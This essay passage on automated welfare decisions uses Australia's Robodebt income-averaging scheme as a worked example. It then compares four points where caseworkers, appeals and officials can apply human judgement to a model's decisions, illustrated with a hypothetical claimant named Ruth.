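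Suppose a student earned $26,000 in half a year of full-time work and claimed benefits for the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit, in simplified form, is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in that fortnight. She was entitled to the full $500 each fortnight she claimed. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce each payment by 0.5 × $850, or $425. The software would then bill her for 13 × $425, or $5,525, though she owed nothing. Her yearly income and the arithmetic were correct, but the software treated an average as a record of what she had earned in each fortnight.

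The government claimed about $1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people in this way. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt it had raised against a woman named Deanna Amato by averaging her income. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

A better model could at most have helped the department choose whom to ask, by predicting which people had uneven incomes. Even a very accurate estimate would not have established what Amato earned in a particular fortnight.

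Following the existing law would have prevented the false debts, because it required officials to work from fortnightly income. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with it. People who work for part of the year are common, and the law had provided for them, so Robodebt is a poor example of a rule that failed to anticipate an unusual case. But legality alone would not have been enough, because if Parliament had authorised averaging, the student would still have received a bill for $5,525 that she did not owe.

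Whether a human reviewer would have helped depends on what the reviewer could do. An officer with time to phone the student's employer would probably have found the mistake in one call, but one who only checked the software's calculation would have approved it, because the calculation was right. Officers had sometimes used averaging themselves before the scheme began.

Several people recognised the problem. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have taken the question to a level of the tribunal that publishes its rulings, but the department did not appeal and continued to use averaging for everyone else. Carney had enough time and information to reach the right answer, but he could decide only the case in front of him.

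### Four places for human judgement

An office has to decide where its caseworkers' limited time will do the most good. Suppose Ruth's office handles 10,000 claims a year and can spare one caseworker for 1,500 hours. The caseworker could spend nine minutes on every claim, or three hours on each of 500. The table compares what reviewers would need in four roles.

| Where people judge | Unlisted considerations that can reach them | Time | Information | Authority |
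|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | Anything in the file, and anything a claimant says if they contact her | Enough to read the file and make a call | The whole file, preferably before the score | To depart from the score without penalty |
| Cases flagged as unusual | Circumstances that leave some trace in the record or in a letter | Hours for each case | The reason for the flag, and the claimant's own account | To halt action and decide afresh |
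| Appeals | Whatever the claimant knows and is willing to disclose | A hearing before any penalty takes effect | The office's reasons and the claimant's reply | To replace the decision and have similar ones reopened |
| Whether to use a model | Dangers to whole groups that staff, claimants or lawyers can foresee | Months beforehand, and regular reviews afterwards | Legal advice, pilot results, and records of overrides and appeals | To refuse the system or switch it off |

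Reviewing every decision gives people the most chances to notice a consideration the model leaves out, but only if they have time to look for it. A reviewer with nine minutes might have time to read the letter from Ruth's refuge, but not to discover that she is in hiding if she never sent one. An office that reviews every decision could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the score, which according to Green can improve how people work with algorithms. It should also avoid anything like Nevada's plan to investigate referees who disagree with the machine's draft.

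A caseworker who received only unusual cases could investigate each one properly, but the computer can detect only what is unusual in the data. A hundred past claimants had records like Ruth's, so hers would look fairly ordinary even though her reasons were unusual. The office could reduce this problem by asking on the form whether any contact would be unsafe, using a language model to search letters for explanations that the columns omit, and letting claimants and frontline staff flag cases themselves. It should also give the caseworker some unflagged claims chosen at random, because finding as many surprises in those as in the flagged ones would show that the flagging isn't working.

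In an appeal, the claimant can raise facts that nobody thought to ask about. That makes appeals the best of the four for bringing up an entirely new consideration, such as the fact that Ruth's former partner could see when she logged in to her video interview. But Ruth has to receive the decision, understand it and feel safe enough to reply. Britain's new rules require the office to tell her about these rights, though a notice sent to her old address would do more harm than good. Carney's experience also suggests that reviewers need a way to affect other cases. For instance, an office could be required to suspend a practice once a tribunal has rejected it, unless the office appeals.

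People who decide whether to use a model at all will never hear about Ruth, but they can ask refuge staff what might happen if investigators visit claimants' registered addresses. They could also compare rival models, as Hildebrandt proposes, or conclude that the purpose is a bad one. Amsterdam's officials shelved their fraud model after the pilot. The lawyers who warned against Robodebt had no power to stop it, and the government was counting on the scheme to save money. The authority to refuse a model should therefore belong to someone whose budget does not depend on whether it is used.

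The four roles suit different parts of Ruth's story. Officials can foresee the danger of a home visit, so they should deal with it before the system makes its first decision, when they can protect every claimant in hiding at once. Her reason for leaving the old address on her claim is personal, and a caseworker will need to hear it before the office asks for any money. The £400 she owes for failing to report two weeks' wages can wait for an appeal, since she knows about the debt and can ask an official to waive it.
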